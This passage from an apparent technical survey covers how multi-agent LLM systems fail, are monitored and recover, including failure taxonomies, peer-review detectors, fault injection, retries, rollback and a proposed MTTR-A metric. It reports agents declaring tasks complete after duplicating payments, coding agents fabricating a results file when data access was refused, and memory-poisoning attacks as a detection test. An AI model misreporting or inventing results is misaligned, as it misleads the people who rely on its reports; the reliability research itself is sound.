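The best-known attempt to classify what goes wrong is Cemri and colleagues' MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Six experts studied 150 traces and derived the categories from what they saw, without starting from a fixed list. The result has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
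| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; derailing from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting inconsistently with stated reasoning |
| Task verification | Ending too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test whether people could apply these labels consistently, Cemri and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

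κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two annotators agree on 94% of labels when chance alone would give 50%, κ is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. The human annotators' actual κ was also 0.88, which is high. A language model that Cemri and colleagues set up as an annotator reached 0.77, and κ was 0.79 for systems outside the original set. The full dataset has 1,642 labeled traces.

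In the freight case, MAST would identify the incomplete check, since the checker verified the arithmetic but not the price. Cemri and colleagues found similarly superficial checking in a chess program. The label is useful because it identifies a safeguard that should have worked, but it doesn't capture the original cause, a missing expiry date. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against treating automated labels as definitive explanations, because several causes often interact.

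MAST also fits some systems better than others. In a 2026 comparison with MAST, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* notes that the original traces came from agents that shared an orchestrator and workspace. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent keeps a private context.

MAST's main limitation for measuring dependability is that it lacks information about time. The shares of its 14 modes add up to about 100%, so they show how common each mode is among failures, but not how many failures to expect in 100 runs or a week of service. A label for repeated steps could mean two wasted calls or two wasted hours. MAST can therefore help identify which problem to fix first, but it can't provide an MTBF or an MTTR.

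Adding two timestamps to every label would help if annotators could agree on them. Even with a high kappa for the kind of failure, annotators may still disagree about when it began, and that moment is difficult to find automatically. According to *AgenTracer*, current reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate at tracing a failed multi-agent run back to its source. Fault injection avoids the problem because the experimenter knows when the fault was introduced.

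### How detectors work, and why quick ones raise false alarms

A detector turns something observable into a score, compares the score with a limit, and raises an alarm if it is on the wrong side. The main difference is where the score comes from:

- *Measurements.* Software records durations, token counts, tool errors or the similarity between texts. This is cheap and fast, but a wrong price can take exactly as long to fetch as a right one.
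- *Model judges.* A separate language model reads part of the trace, along with instructions about what to look for, and returns a grade or verdict. It can notice problems of meaning, but it costs more and makes mistakes of its own.
- *Peer review.* Other agents in the system grade a piece of work before anyone uses it. They may have the right expertise, but they may also share the author's blind spots.

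Every detector has to balance late detection against false alarms. Chen and colleagues' first round of review provides realistic figures: it flagged about 90% of outputs from degraded agents and 5% of outputs from healthy ones. Suppose an alarm requires k flagged outputs in a row, and each output is flagged independently with probability p. The average wait for an alarm is then 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ outputs.

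| Flags in a row needed | Average wait when the agent is degraded | Average wait for a false alarm when it is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 outputs | 20 outputs |
| 2 | 2.3 outputs | 420 outputs |
| 3 | 3.7 outputs | 8,420 outputs |

Waiting for a second flag looks very useful, since it makes false alarms 21 times rarer and the agent produces only about one extra output in the meantime. But that output could do more harm if it is a payment or a medical recommendation. The reduction in false alarms is also smaller if flags come in clusters, as they would when a healthy agent gets several hard tasks in a row.

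### MeshHeal: peer review at two speeds

*MeshHeal* is worth studying in detail because Chen and colleagues specify every threshold and measure detection delay directly. Their main system has six agents and no orchestrator. Every task needs two abilities, and no agent has both, so agents pass work to neighbors. To create a gray failure, they secretly replace an agent's strong model, gpt-oss-120b, with a much weaker one, Llama 3.2 1B. The agent still replies promptly and in the right format.

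The fast part of the system protects the current task. A neighbor with the relevant ability grades each output three times, from 0 to 1, and the median becomes the first score. Two reviewers then take a closer look if any of these is true:

- the median is 0.40 or lower;
- the standard deviation of the three grades is at least 0.55;
- the agent is already under suspicion, or the job is a test of whether it has recovered.

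The reviewers grade the output separately, read each other's explanations and grade it again. If their average is 0.40 or lower, they draft corrections, which a healthy agent combines into a replacement. (Three grades between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.577, so the second trigger works only when one grade almost completely contradicts the other two.)

The slow part decides whether the agent itself has deteriorated. For each output, its controller, the ordinary software that manages the agent, calculates a shortfall: the average recent score of healthy neighbors on the same kind of work, minus this agent's score. It averages the last eight shortfalls to get x̄, and then computes

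z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10),

where m is the median of the healthy neighbors' own average shortfalls and p₂₅ is their 25th percentile. So z measures how far the agent has fallen behind its peers, in units of how much healthy peers normally vary. After at least three comparable outputs, the controller puts the agent in one of three states:

- *Normal*, while z is below 1.2. The agent works as usual.
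- *Watched*, when z reaches 1.2. The agent still gets work, but two reviewers check all of it.
- *Isolated*, when z reaches 2.0 twice in a row. The agent gets no ordinary work, only an occasional test job, at least ten tasks apart. Good results on those can move it back to watched and then to normal.

In one of Chen and colleagues' audits, outputs from healthy agents scored 0.89 on average and those from degraded agents 0.08. Suppose an agent's last eight scores were all 0.89, its peers have the same average, and the denominator of z is at its minimum of 0.10. The first score of 0.08 raises x̄ to 0.81 / 8, or 0.10, which makes z about 1.0. The second raises z to 2.0 and the third to 3.0, so the third bad output triggers isolation. By the same arithmetic, an agent whose scores slipped from 0.89 to 0.79 would settle at a z of 1.0 and stay "normal" forever. The thresholds that prevent false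 alarms also prevent the detector from ever reacting to declines below a certain size.

Chen and colleagues measured how long isolation and recovery took on a series of 630 mathematics problems, repeated five times, in which two agents deteriorated and later recovered. The system isolated one agent after 8.0 tasks on average (between 2 and 16) and the other after 12.4 (between 6 and 22). After their strong models were restored, the agents took 46 and 45 tasks to return to normal status. These delays are measured in tasks across the whole system, so converting them to minutes requires knowing how many tasks the system handles per minute.

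Detection latency also depends on what counts as detection. In one run, an agent deteriorated at task 127, and the system had it under watch by task 129 and isolated it at task 132. The latency was two tasks if detection means putting the agent under watch, and five if it means isolating it. Chen and colleagues report five.

Users had some protection in the meantime. In an audit of final answers sent to reviewers for replacement, the reviewers corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and made only 1 of 32 right answers wrong. In a separate test across three benchmarks, accuracy with two degraded agents was 83.9%, compared with 80.7% for Symphony, the strongest rival method, which used more than twice as many tokens. In the 630-problem series, the lead after the first deterioration was only 0.6 percentage points (81.2% against 80.6%), but the method still used fewer tokens than Symphony.

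Comparing agents with their peers also worked better than simpler rules. Across two pairs of strong and weak models, with four degraded and eight healthy agents in total:

- a fixed limit on each agent's own scores caught all four degraded agents but isolated four healthy ones;
- CUSUM, a classic method that adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, missed one degraded agent and isolated two healthy ones;
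- the comparison with peers made no mistakes.

Twelve agents is a small sample, and swapping in a far weaker model causes an obvious decline, although one pair used a less drastic swap. More fundamentally, a comparison with peers can't reveal a problem that all the peers share. If every researcher in the freight company used the same outdated pages, and no reviewer had a better source, their scores would stay level and z would stay near zero.

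### LumiMAS: monitoring live runs

Solomon and colleagues' *LumiMAS* watches from outside and needs no cooperation from the agents. It works in four steps:

1. *Logging.* It records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a model or tool, and the text the models produce.
2. *Reconstruction.* An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to restore it, learns from normal runs. One version handles measurements such as duration and token counts, another handles the meaning of the text, and a third combines the two.
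3. *Threshold.* The network restores familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.
4. *Explanation.* One language-model agent classifies the problem, or dismisses the alarm as harmless, and another tries to identify which agent caused it.

For each of the applications they tested, Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs. Their tests then used 200 runs, half of them faulty. The results below are for agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

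| Problem | Detector | Faulty runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts) | Model judge | 21% | 6% |
| Hallucination | *LumiMAS*, combined | 65% | 12% |
| Hallucination | Repeating the work five times and comparing | 84% | 47% |
| Poisoned memory | Model judge | 89% | 30% |
| Poisoned memory | *LumiMAS*, text only | 71% | 28% |
| Poisoned memory | *LumiMAS*, combined | 61% | 65% |

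In the hallucination rows, catching more hallucinations also meant raising more false alarms, as usual. Poisoned memory, in which an attacker plants false information in a database the agents rely on, is the problem most like the freight company's stale price. The combined detector did worse than chance on poisoned memory. An agent takes about as long and uses about as many tokens to look up a false fact as a true one, so those measurements added mostly noise.

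Averaged over five kinds of problem, the combined detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs and flagged 26.7% of normal ones. Those rates look tolerable when half of all runs are faulty, but most companies would have stopped using a system that failed that often. If only 10 runs in 1,000 are faulty, the detector catches about 8 of them and raises 264 false alarms, so about 3% of its alarms are real. Solomon and colleagues report that the classifying agent removes about 60% of the false alarms on average. That would still leave more than 100, and the operator would need to choose a stricter threshold and miss more failures.

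*LumiMAS* takes 0.057 seconds on average to judge a log, while the fastest approaches based on language models take 8.4 seconds. Detection latency also includes the time between the onset of the error and the start of this check. If an agent invents a fact in the first minute of a 20-minute run and the monitor examines the log at the end, the latency is about 19 minutes with either method.

### The most conspicuous faults are not the most harmful

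Experiments with AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool, suggest that serious faults can be hard to spot. The tool intercepts the replies that a model's servers send to an agent and alters them in one of six ways. Two produce crashes (a server error or a timeout), two leave something out (an empty reply, or one cut off at 30% of its length), and two change the content (garbled characters or the wrong format). The tool's developers tested these faults on five agent systems with four language models.

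According to the AgentChaos project's website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, agents usually noticed crashes and tried again, but empty and truncated replies tended to pass as valid and spread to other agents. Truncation reduced the share of tasks solved more than any other fault, but the diagnostic methods tested recognized it only 4.3% of the time. Picking one of the six faults at random would be right about 17% of the time, so the methods were systematically mistaking truncation for something else. Developers make the same mistake, according to the website, and blame the model's ability. Across all the faults, the methods identified the type less than 53% of the time and the affected step less than 56% of the time.

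In the freight system, for example, a reply could break off after the line for Carrier B, leaving the orchestrator with two well-formed quotes and no sign that there was a third.

The harm from a damaged reply seems to depend on whether the reply still looks complete. In the AgentChaos tests, garbled text in the model's replies lowered performance by less than 7 percentage points, the smallest drop from any altered-content fault, probably because the damage is obvious. The developers also claim on their software page that altered content is the most dangerous kind of fault because it is the hardest to detect, but their own results don't support this.

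Faults in tools show a similar pattern. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on ten cases of each of twelve faults. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 cases out of ten, depending on the fault, when the tool failed to run properly, such as by timing out, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned poor-quality data. For the weakest agent, retrying raised the pass rate after timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. When the data were stale, retrying, like restarting, returned the same outdated data, and no remedy raised that agent's pass rate above about 4 in 10.

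Making a fault worse sometimes improves a system's results. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) inserted errors into a fifth of the messages in six systems built on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Three of the systems did better when the error rate within those messages rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for corrections.

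Comparing a run with an identical one that had no fault can reveal a quiet fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) made this comparison using 275 controlled runs of five agent systems. Language models were poor at identifying the type and location of a fault from the recorded data alone. Adding a fault-free run for comparison improved their diagnoses of some faults, including a few that were nearly impossible to identify without it. Live systems seldom have a fault-free run to compare against, because operators don't process every freight request twice, once with tools known to be working.

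## What counts as recovery

Recovery time needs an end point as well as a starting point, and people use the word "recovery" for at least four different ones:

- *Resumption:* the agent or tool is running again and producing output.
- *Correction:* the system no longer holds the wrong state, such as a false price, a corrupted file or a mistaken record of what has happened.
- *Repair:* somebody has reversed the damage outside the system, for example by refunding a customer.
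- *Completion:* the user has the result they asked for.

These can happen days apart. Suppose the freight company asks an agent on Friday afternoon to pay Carrier B's €2,640 invoice and then write a report on the week's shipping costs.

| Time | Event | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 14:00 | The agent orders the payment. The bank pays, but its confirmation gets lost | None |
| Friday 14:01 | The request times out and the agent orders the payment again. The bank pays a second time and confirms | Resumption |
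| Friday 14:10 | The agent delivers the cost report, which is correct because its figures come from the invoices | Completion |
| Monday 09:30 | A bookkeeper compares the company's ledger with the bank statement and enters the second payment | Correction |
| Wednesday 11:00 | Carrier B returns the extra €2,640 | Repair |

The agent's records first became wrong at 14:00 on Friday. Counted from then, recovery took one minute, ten minutes, 67.5 hours or 117 hours.

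Candea and colleagues measured resumption at the Mercury ground station, which made sense because they assumed that a restart would cure the fault. Benchmarks mostly score completion. Correction is the best of the four criteria for measuring availability, because until Monday the agent would have given a wrong answer to anyone who asked how much the company had paid Carrier B. Repair needs to be timed separately, because it depends on how fast Carrier B's accounts department works and sometimes never happens. The company should write whichever criterion it picks as a test that somebody can run, such as "the ledger and the bank statement list the same payments".

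Completing a task is an especially weak sign of recovery. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave agents jobs such as billing customers, disrupted their requests, and scored the results in two ways. Task success required every intended effect to be in place at the end, with no damage to unrelated records. "Exactly-once" success also required that no action had happened more times than intended, so a double charge counted as a failure even if it was later refunded. Across four models and nine ways of handling errors, task success never fell below 98%, while exactly-once success ranged from 48% to 88%. In Li's main experiment, agents duplicated an action in 1,279 runs and reported the task as completed in 90% of them.

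### Reversing what has already happened

*Compensation* means taking an action that reverses an earlier one. In the classic scheme, called a saga, a program splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

*AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists three ways this falls short of a true undo. Other parties can see the original effect until the compensation runs, some effects (such as a sent email) cannot be reversed, and the result is only equivalent to the original state. Carrier B's refund restored the company's balance, but the company had been €2,640 short for five days. If another payment bounced during that time, the refund would not reverse that.

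Compensation is itself an operation that can fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), reversing one agent's work may also require coordination with whatever other agents have done since. For example, if a second agent has already deducted the overpayment from Carrier B's next invoice, a refund would leave that invoice partly unpaid.

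### Five recovery mechanisms

Designers of agent systems mostly rely on five mechanisms, each of which suits some faults and can aggravate others:

| Mechanism | How it works | Faults it suits | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent or its software repeats the call | Dropped connections, rate limits | Makes a payment twice |
| Replanning | The agent abandons its plan and works out another | A wrong approach, a tool that is gone for good | Discards good work |
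| Rollback | Software restores a saved copy of the agent's state | Corrupted files, a false belief acquired since the copy | Erases the agent's record of outside effects that still stand |
| Fallback | The system switches to another tool, another model or a reduced service | An outage of one component | Lowers quality without telling anyone |
| Human approval | A person must agree before the agent continues | Irreversible actions, unclear outcomes | Adds delay, and the person may approve a mistake |

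### Retries and repeatable actions

A retry uses few resources and often works, but it is risky after a timeout. An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether its request was lost, in which case it should send the request again, or only the confirmation was lost, in which case it should not.

Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services over 25,930 runs. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

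Checking often failed when the request was delayed rather than lost. When the service carried out the request 90 seconds after receiving it, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found no payment, and sent another request, and then the original also went through. Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent this in general. An agent that always finishes the job when a request is lost must resend it at some point. If the original is instead delayed until after that point, the agent has seen the same evidence, so it still resends and causes a duplicate.

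Waiting before the check helps if the delay has a known limit. With the 90-second delay, waiting two minutes gave 99% exactly-once success. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

A better solution is to make the action *idempotent*, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request and reuses it when retrying, and the bank carries out each label only once. When Li changed the services to accept keys for every such action, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In the remaining cases, the agent left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. But automatic retries by software, made before the model had seen the error, cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%.

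Idempotency keys prevent duplicates, but an agent can't use them to find out what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) separates these two problems by experiment. Xu recorded 96 responses from two language models to 24 cases, such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them while injecting ten kinds of fault, including crashes just before or just after an action. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, and used a log at the target, separate from the agent's own records, to check what had happened.

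The full system wrote each intended action in a ledger beforehand, gave it an identity that let the target reject repeats, and asked the target after a crash whether the action had taken effect. This last step is called reconciliation. Xu then removed parts of the system, with these results on each platform:

| Version | Repeated actions | Actions with no final entry in the ledger | Outcome unknown to the system |
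|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Each of three simpler systems | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, there was no damage outside the system to repair, but the system never determined whether its action had worked, so it had not recovered by the correction criterion. In another comparison, the full system recovered in all 300 trials, compared with 200 of 300 without the ledger functions.

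A follow-up with lost or delayed replies showed the same pattern. The simpler systems repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full system never did. In the simpler systems' other trials, the action was changing a case from one status to another, and the target refused the second request because it checked the case's current status first.

With this protection, the full system ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its evidence. Recovery was quick, with a median of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 on Linux, but Xu measured from the start of the recovery procedure, so these times exclude detection. The 96 responses contained only 42 distinct actions, and all of them ran against a target that Xu built to respect the identities, although many real services would not.

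### Replanning and rollback

Restarting from scratch discards an agent's correct work along with its wrong plan. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets the agent go back only part of the way. Before each decision by the model, the software saves a checkpoint of the conversation so far and the files in the agent's workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The software then restores the conversation and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

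On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it simply carried on after mistakes, and 87.8% with rollback. All the parts were needed:

- Without restoring the files, success was 43.9%.
- Without the note, it was 51.2%.
- Without restoring the conversation, it was 65.9%.

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than no rollback, presumably because the agent was working from a history that no longer matched the files.

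On a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that restarted with notes from earlier attempts solved 70.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for agents that carried on and 83.1% for agents that used rollback. One of the engineering tasks suggests why restarting did worse. An agent had to repair a software library and then produce a catalog without altering six deliberately damaged files. It restarted 26 times, losing its finished repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. With rollback, it returned to the point just before the catalog step and kept the repairs.

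However, agents in the engineering benchmark had unusual help, because after every submission they received a message identifying the requirement they had failed. The freight agent received no such message about its second payment.

Rollback also restores only the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the freight company restored Friday's agent to its state at 13:59, both payments would stand and the agent would have no memory of either, so it might well pay a third time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this kind of failure, in which a restarted agent repeats actions it has already taken. A safe rollback needs a record of outside actions that the restoration doesn't erase.

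### Fallback and human approval

A fallback keeps the service running when a component is down. If the carrier's booking system stops responding, the checker could use last week's price list instead. This counts as resumption, but the service is correct only if the dispatcher can accept an old price. The checker should therefore state in its answer that the price is old. Otherwise the outage becomes a silent failure, because the dispatcher can't tell that the price may be wrong.

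Human approval helps when the person knows something the agent doesn't. In Li's tests, agents could ask a simulated operator, who looked up what had happened and answered after 15 minutes. When a service offered no way to check an action, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs with a relevant fault and duplicated 13% of the actions. When they could check for themselves, they did, and duplicated about 30% because they trusted checks that couldn't detect a slow request.

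A safeguard can also make an agent less likely to ask the operator. Li added software that told models it would verify an action before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of runs with slow requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%.

Real approvers may be less useful than Li's operator, who always had access to the truth. For example, a bookkeeper who sees only "Payment timed out. Try again?" would probably approve the retry.

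### Choosing the mechanism automatically

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that tries to match the recovery mechanism to the fault. It watches for signs of trouble, infers the type of fault, picks a response, and checks the result. It retries after a timeout, repairs the arguments of a rejected call, and replaces stale data. When it has used up its budget of attempts, time or money, it hands the problem to a person or stops.

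On 100 simulated tasks, the method with a diagnosis step succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% and 93.8% for two simpler methods, retrying alone and replanning everything. The gap was wider when each method had only one recovery attempt, with success rates of 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2% respectively. Removing the diagnosis step lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7% in runs where faults could occur, so the benefit didn't come only from trying more often.

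The simulation makes retries more likely to succeed, though, because the benchmark draws new faults for each attempt. Its stale data therefore often disappear on their own, unlike the freight system's stored page, and retrying alone succeeded in 73.1% of the runs with stale data. Tests with a live model were also too easy to separate the methods, since each of the three completed all 30 of its runs. Although every run was completed, retrying alone recorded a successful recovery in 20.0% of runs, and each of the other two methods did so in 46.7%.

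### How the error message reaches the agent

An agent often has to choose a recovery mechanism itself, based on an error message. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, found that the choice depends on both the message's content and its position in the conversation.

One study tested 13 openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on three kinds of error. The right action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change the call after a fixable error such as an empty field, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

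A model normally receives an error in the result of the failed tool call. When temporary errors arrived this way in the first study, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a user message, the same five almost always chose correctly after temporary and fixable errors. Adding a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped most models.

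But removing the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models, which no longer stopped when they should:

| Llama-3.3-70B after an error it can't fix | Stops and tells the user |
|---|---|
| Error left in the tool result | 95% |
| Failed call removed, error and advice in a user message | 2% |
| Failed call kept, error and advice in a new user message after it | 100% |

When the failed call was missing, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" made no difference in 60 attempts with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a new user message after the failed call fixed the problem in 59 of 60 attempts.

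Woo and colleagues then built the last arrangement in the table into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with tool failures, this change raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark. The software recognized errors by their wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, so better recognition might bring larger gains.

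A small test with a coding agent also gave an example of an improvised fallback. When a data service refused access, agents without the new software still wrote a results file in a third of runs with one model and half with another. They had no data, so they must have made up the contents. Agents with the software reported the problem in all 12 runs.

Advice to retry would have been harmful on Friday at 14:01. Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects, and they recommend limiting such advice to calls that only read data or are otherwise safe to repeat.

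### How often agents recover on their own

The experiments so far gave agents faults or tools that the researchers had chosen. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, instead studied errors that agents made in ordinary benchmark runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces with 1,403 errors. For each error, they recorded up to three moments:

- *Onset* is the first step at which the error appears.
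- *Recognition* is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something specifically to correct it.
- *Recovery* is the first step at which the observed state meets a criterion written for that error, such as the right page being open again.

In one trace, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognized the error at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8. Recovery therefore took five steps, two to recognize the error and three to correct it.

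Two language models labeled the traces independently. Three student researchers then checked every label and discussed the whole trace again whenever the models disagreed. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their judgment.

Recovery here means that the agent corrects the local error or finds a valid way around it. The agent doesn't have to finish the task or show that it noticed the error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, it gave no visible sign of noticing. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then choose the right product.

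| | Computer tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks (Online-Mind2Web) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 986 | 273 |
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median recovery | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The two groups aren't directly comparable. The computer tasks used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, while the web tasks used GPT-5. The web traces also had no screenshots that could confirm a recovery. All four models are now old.

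The medians leave out the 678 errors that agents never recovered from, a problem that affects any average recovery time. On the computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, but the medians do not show this difference, because both models had a median of two steps on the tasks they shared.

Agents typically recognized an error about one step after making it, and most of the long delays came between recognition and correction. In the freight case, by contrast, detection took 72 of the 73 hours. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because an agent that never notices an error will often never recover from it, leaving no recovery time to measure.

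Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with the final result in 727 traces that contained errors:

| Errors the agent recovered from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Recovering from some errors was apparently no better than recovering from none, which makes sense if a single remaining error is enough to spoil the result. But the "some" group can only contain traces with at least two errors, and these may come from harder tasks.

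The figures also don't prove that recovery causes completion. A stronger model or an easier task makes both more likely. In some failed runs, the unrecovered error and the failed task may be the same event counted twice, as when an agent saves a file under the wrong name and stops. A causal test would copy a run at the moment of an error, help only some of the copies, and compare the results. Zhuang and colleagues did something close to this with 50 runs that had got stuck. Starting from identical points, agents with rollback completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents without it.

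The table shows that local recovery and task completion are different measurements. Agents failed 40% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, and completed about 20% of the tasks in which they recovered from none.

An operator who could tell early which errors an agent won't recover from would know when to step in. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict this from up to five steps of the trace, ending at the error. The system identified between 59% and 75% of these errors, depending on the model that ran the agent. They didn't test whether stepping in at those points would have helped.

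All of these traces come from single agents, so ReInBench can't show how often one agent catches another's mistake or passes it on.

### What the next agent can rebuild

One agent's error may reach the next agent before anyone notices it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* that recovery then depends on *re-derivability*, or how much of the needed information an agent can work out again from the original problem.

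Researchers built a line of four agents to solve 120 math problems. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed the result, and the fourth formatted it. Each later agent saw only the message from the agent before it. The researchers inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message and varied how many of the later agents could also see the original problem.

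The last two columns below give the accuracy with the fault as a share of the accuracy that the same arrangement had without it.

| Model | Accuracy of one direct call | Accuracy of the pipeline, no fault | Share kept after the fault, problem hidden | Share kept, problem shown to all three later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 29% | 71% |
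| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 67% | 96% |

(Llama's high shares mean little, because it solved so few problems that the fault had no detectable cost.)

Nearly all of the benefit came from showing the problem to the agent that received the faulty message. For Qwen3-14B, this alone raised the share from 37% to 76%, using about 60 extra tokens per problem. The improvement came from the problem's content. When Bu and colleagues replaced all the problem's words with blanks, the share was only 22%.

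Some of the improvement isn't recovery. Showing Qwen3-14B the problem raised its accuracy by 39 percentage points with the fault, but also by 30 points without it, so most of the gain came from fixing a pipeline that lost information even without the fault. Phi-4 is a clearer case of recovery, because its accuracy rose 39 points with the fault and fell about one point without it. A single direct call also beat the original fault-free pipeline on three of the four models, so these problems may not have needed a team.

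Giving the agents all the earlier messages was no substitute for giving them the problem itself. Under the fault, it made no detectable difference to accuracy for three models and lowered Llama's by 7.5 points. The fault was in the first message, so a fuller history passed it to more agents.

The same applied to an added inspector, an agent that reviews the others' work. Under the fault, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it couldn't. On both Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem didn't correct a single answer. In a pipeline with no fault, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 points on Llama.

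For the freight company, this means the checker should see the dispatcher's original request. If the orchestrator did not pass on the five-day deadline, the checker could find it there and reject Carrier C. The request would not help the checker correct the €61 figure, because the dispatcher never knew the current price.

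## MTTR-A, a proposed mean time to recovery for agent systems

Duan and colleagues timed individual errors, but a company that runs an agent system may also want a single recovery time for the whole system, comparable to the repair times engineers report for servers. In *MTTR-A*, Barak Or (2025) proposed such a measure, "Mean Time-to-Recovery for Agentic Systems". The proposal starts from the premise that a system can be running while its agents' reasoning has gone wrong, and that existing monitoring tools describe such faults without measuring how quickly the system recovers from them.

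### From single episodes to a system score

The raw material is a log of episodes. Each has a time when the system detected a fault and a time when it was reasoning coherently again, and the difference is the recovery time D. If agent i recovers Mᵢ times, its score is the ordinary average,

MTTR-Aᵢ = (D₁ + … + D_Mᵢ) / Mᵢ,

and a system of N agents gets the average of its agents' scores:

MTTR-A = (MTTR-A₁ + … + MTTR-A_N) / N.

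A few recoveries may take far longer than the rest, for instance when a person has to approve something, and these raise the mean. For this reason, Or adds a median version, MedTTR-A, the middle value of all the recovery times in the system.

The proposal also splits each recovery time into parts:

recovery time = detection time + decision time + execution time.

Decision time is how long the system takes to choose a recovery action, and execution time is how long the action takes. Dividing recovery time this way is probably the most useful part of the proposal. In the freight case, detection took 72 hours and everything else took one hour. A daily price check would have saved the company at least two days, compared with the less than an hour that a faster engineer could have saved.

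Or's taxonomy has five families of recovery actions: automatic recovery (such as retries and rollback), human involvement, governance (such as isolating a risky action), coordination between agents, and safety shutdowns. An operator who logs the action taken in each episode can compare how long different actions take.

MTBF here means the average time from a recovery to the next fault, again averaged over the agents. The last metric, the normalized recovery ratio, combines the two averages:

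NRR = 1 − MTTR-A / MTBF.

According to Or, values near 1 indicate that a system recovers quickly relative to how often it fails, and values near or below zero indicate unstable recovery.

### NRR as a lower bound on availability

NRR divides the average recovery time by the average *running* time. Dividing by *total* time, which is longer, would give the share of time that the system is down. NRR therefore overstates the loss and so can't exceed availability.

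To prove this, let a = MTTR / MTBF, which is never negative. Availability is MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR), or 1 / (1 + a), and NRR is 1 − a. Since

(1 − a)(1 + a) = 1 − a² ≤ 1,

dividing by 1 + a gives

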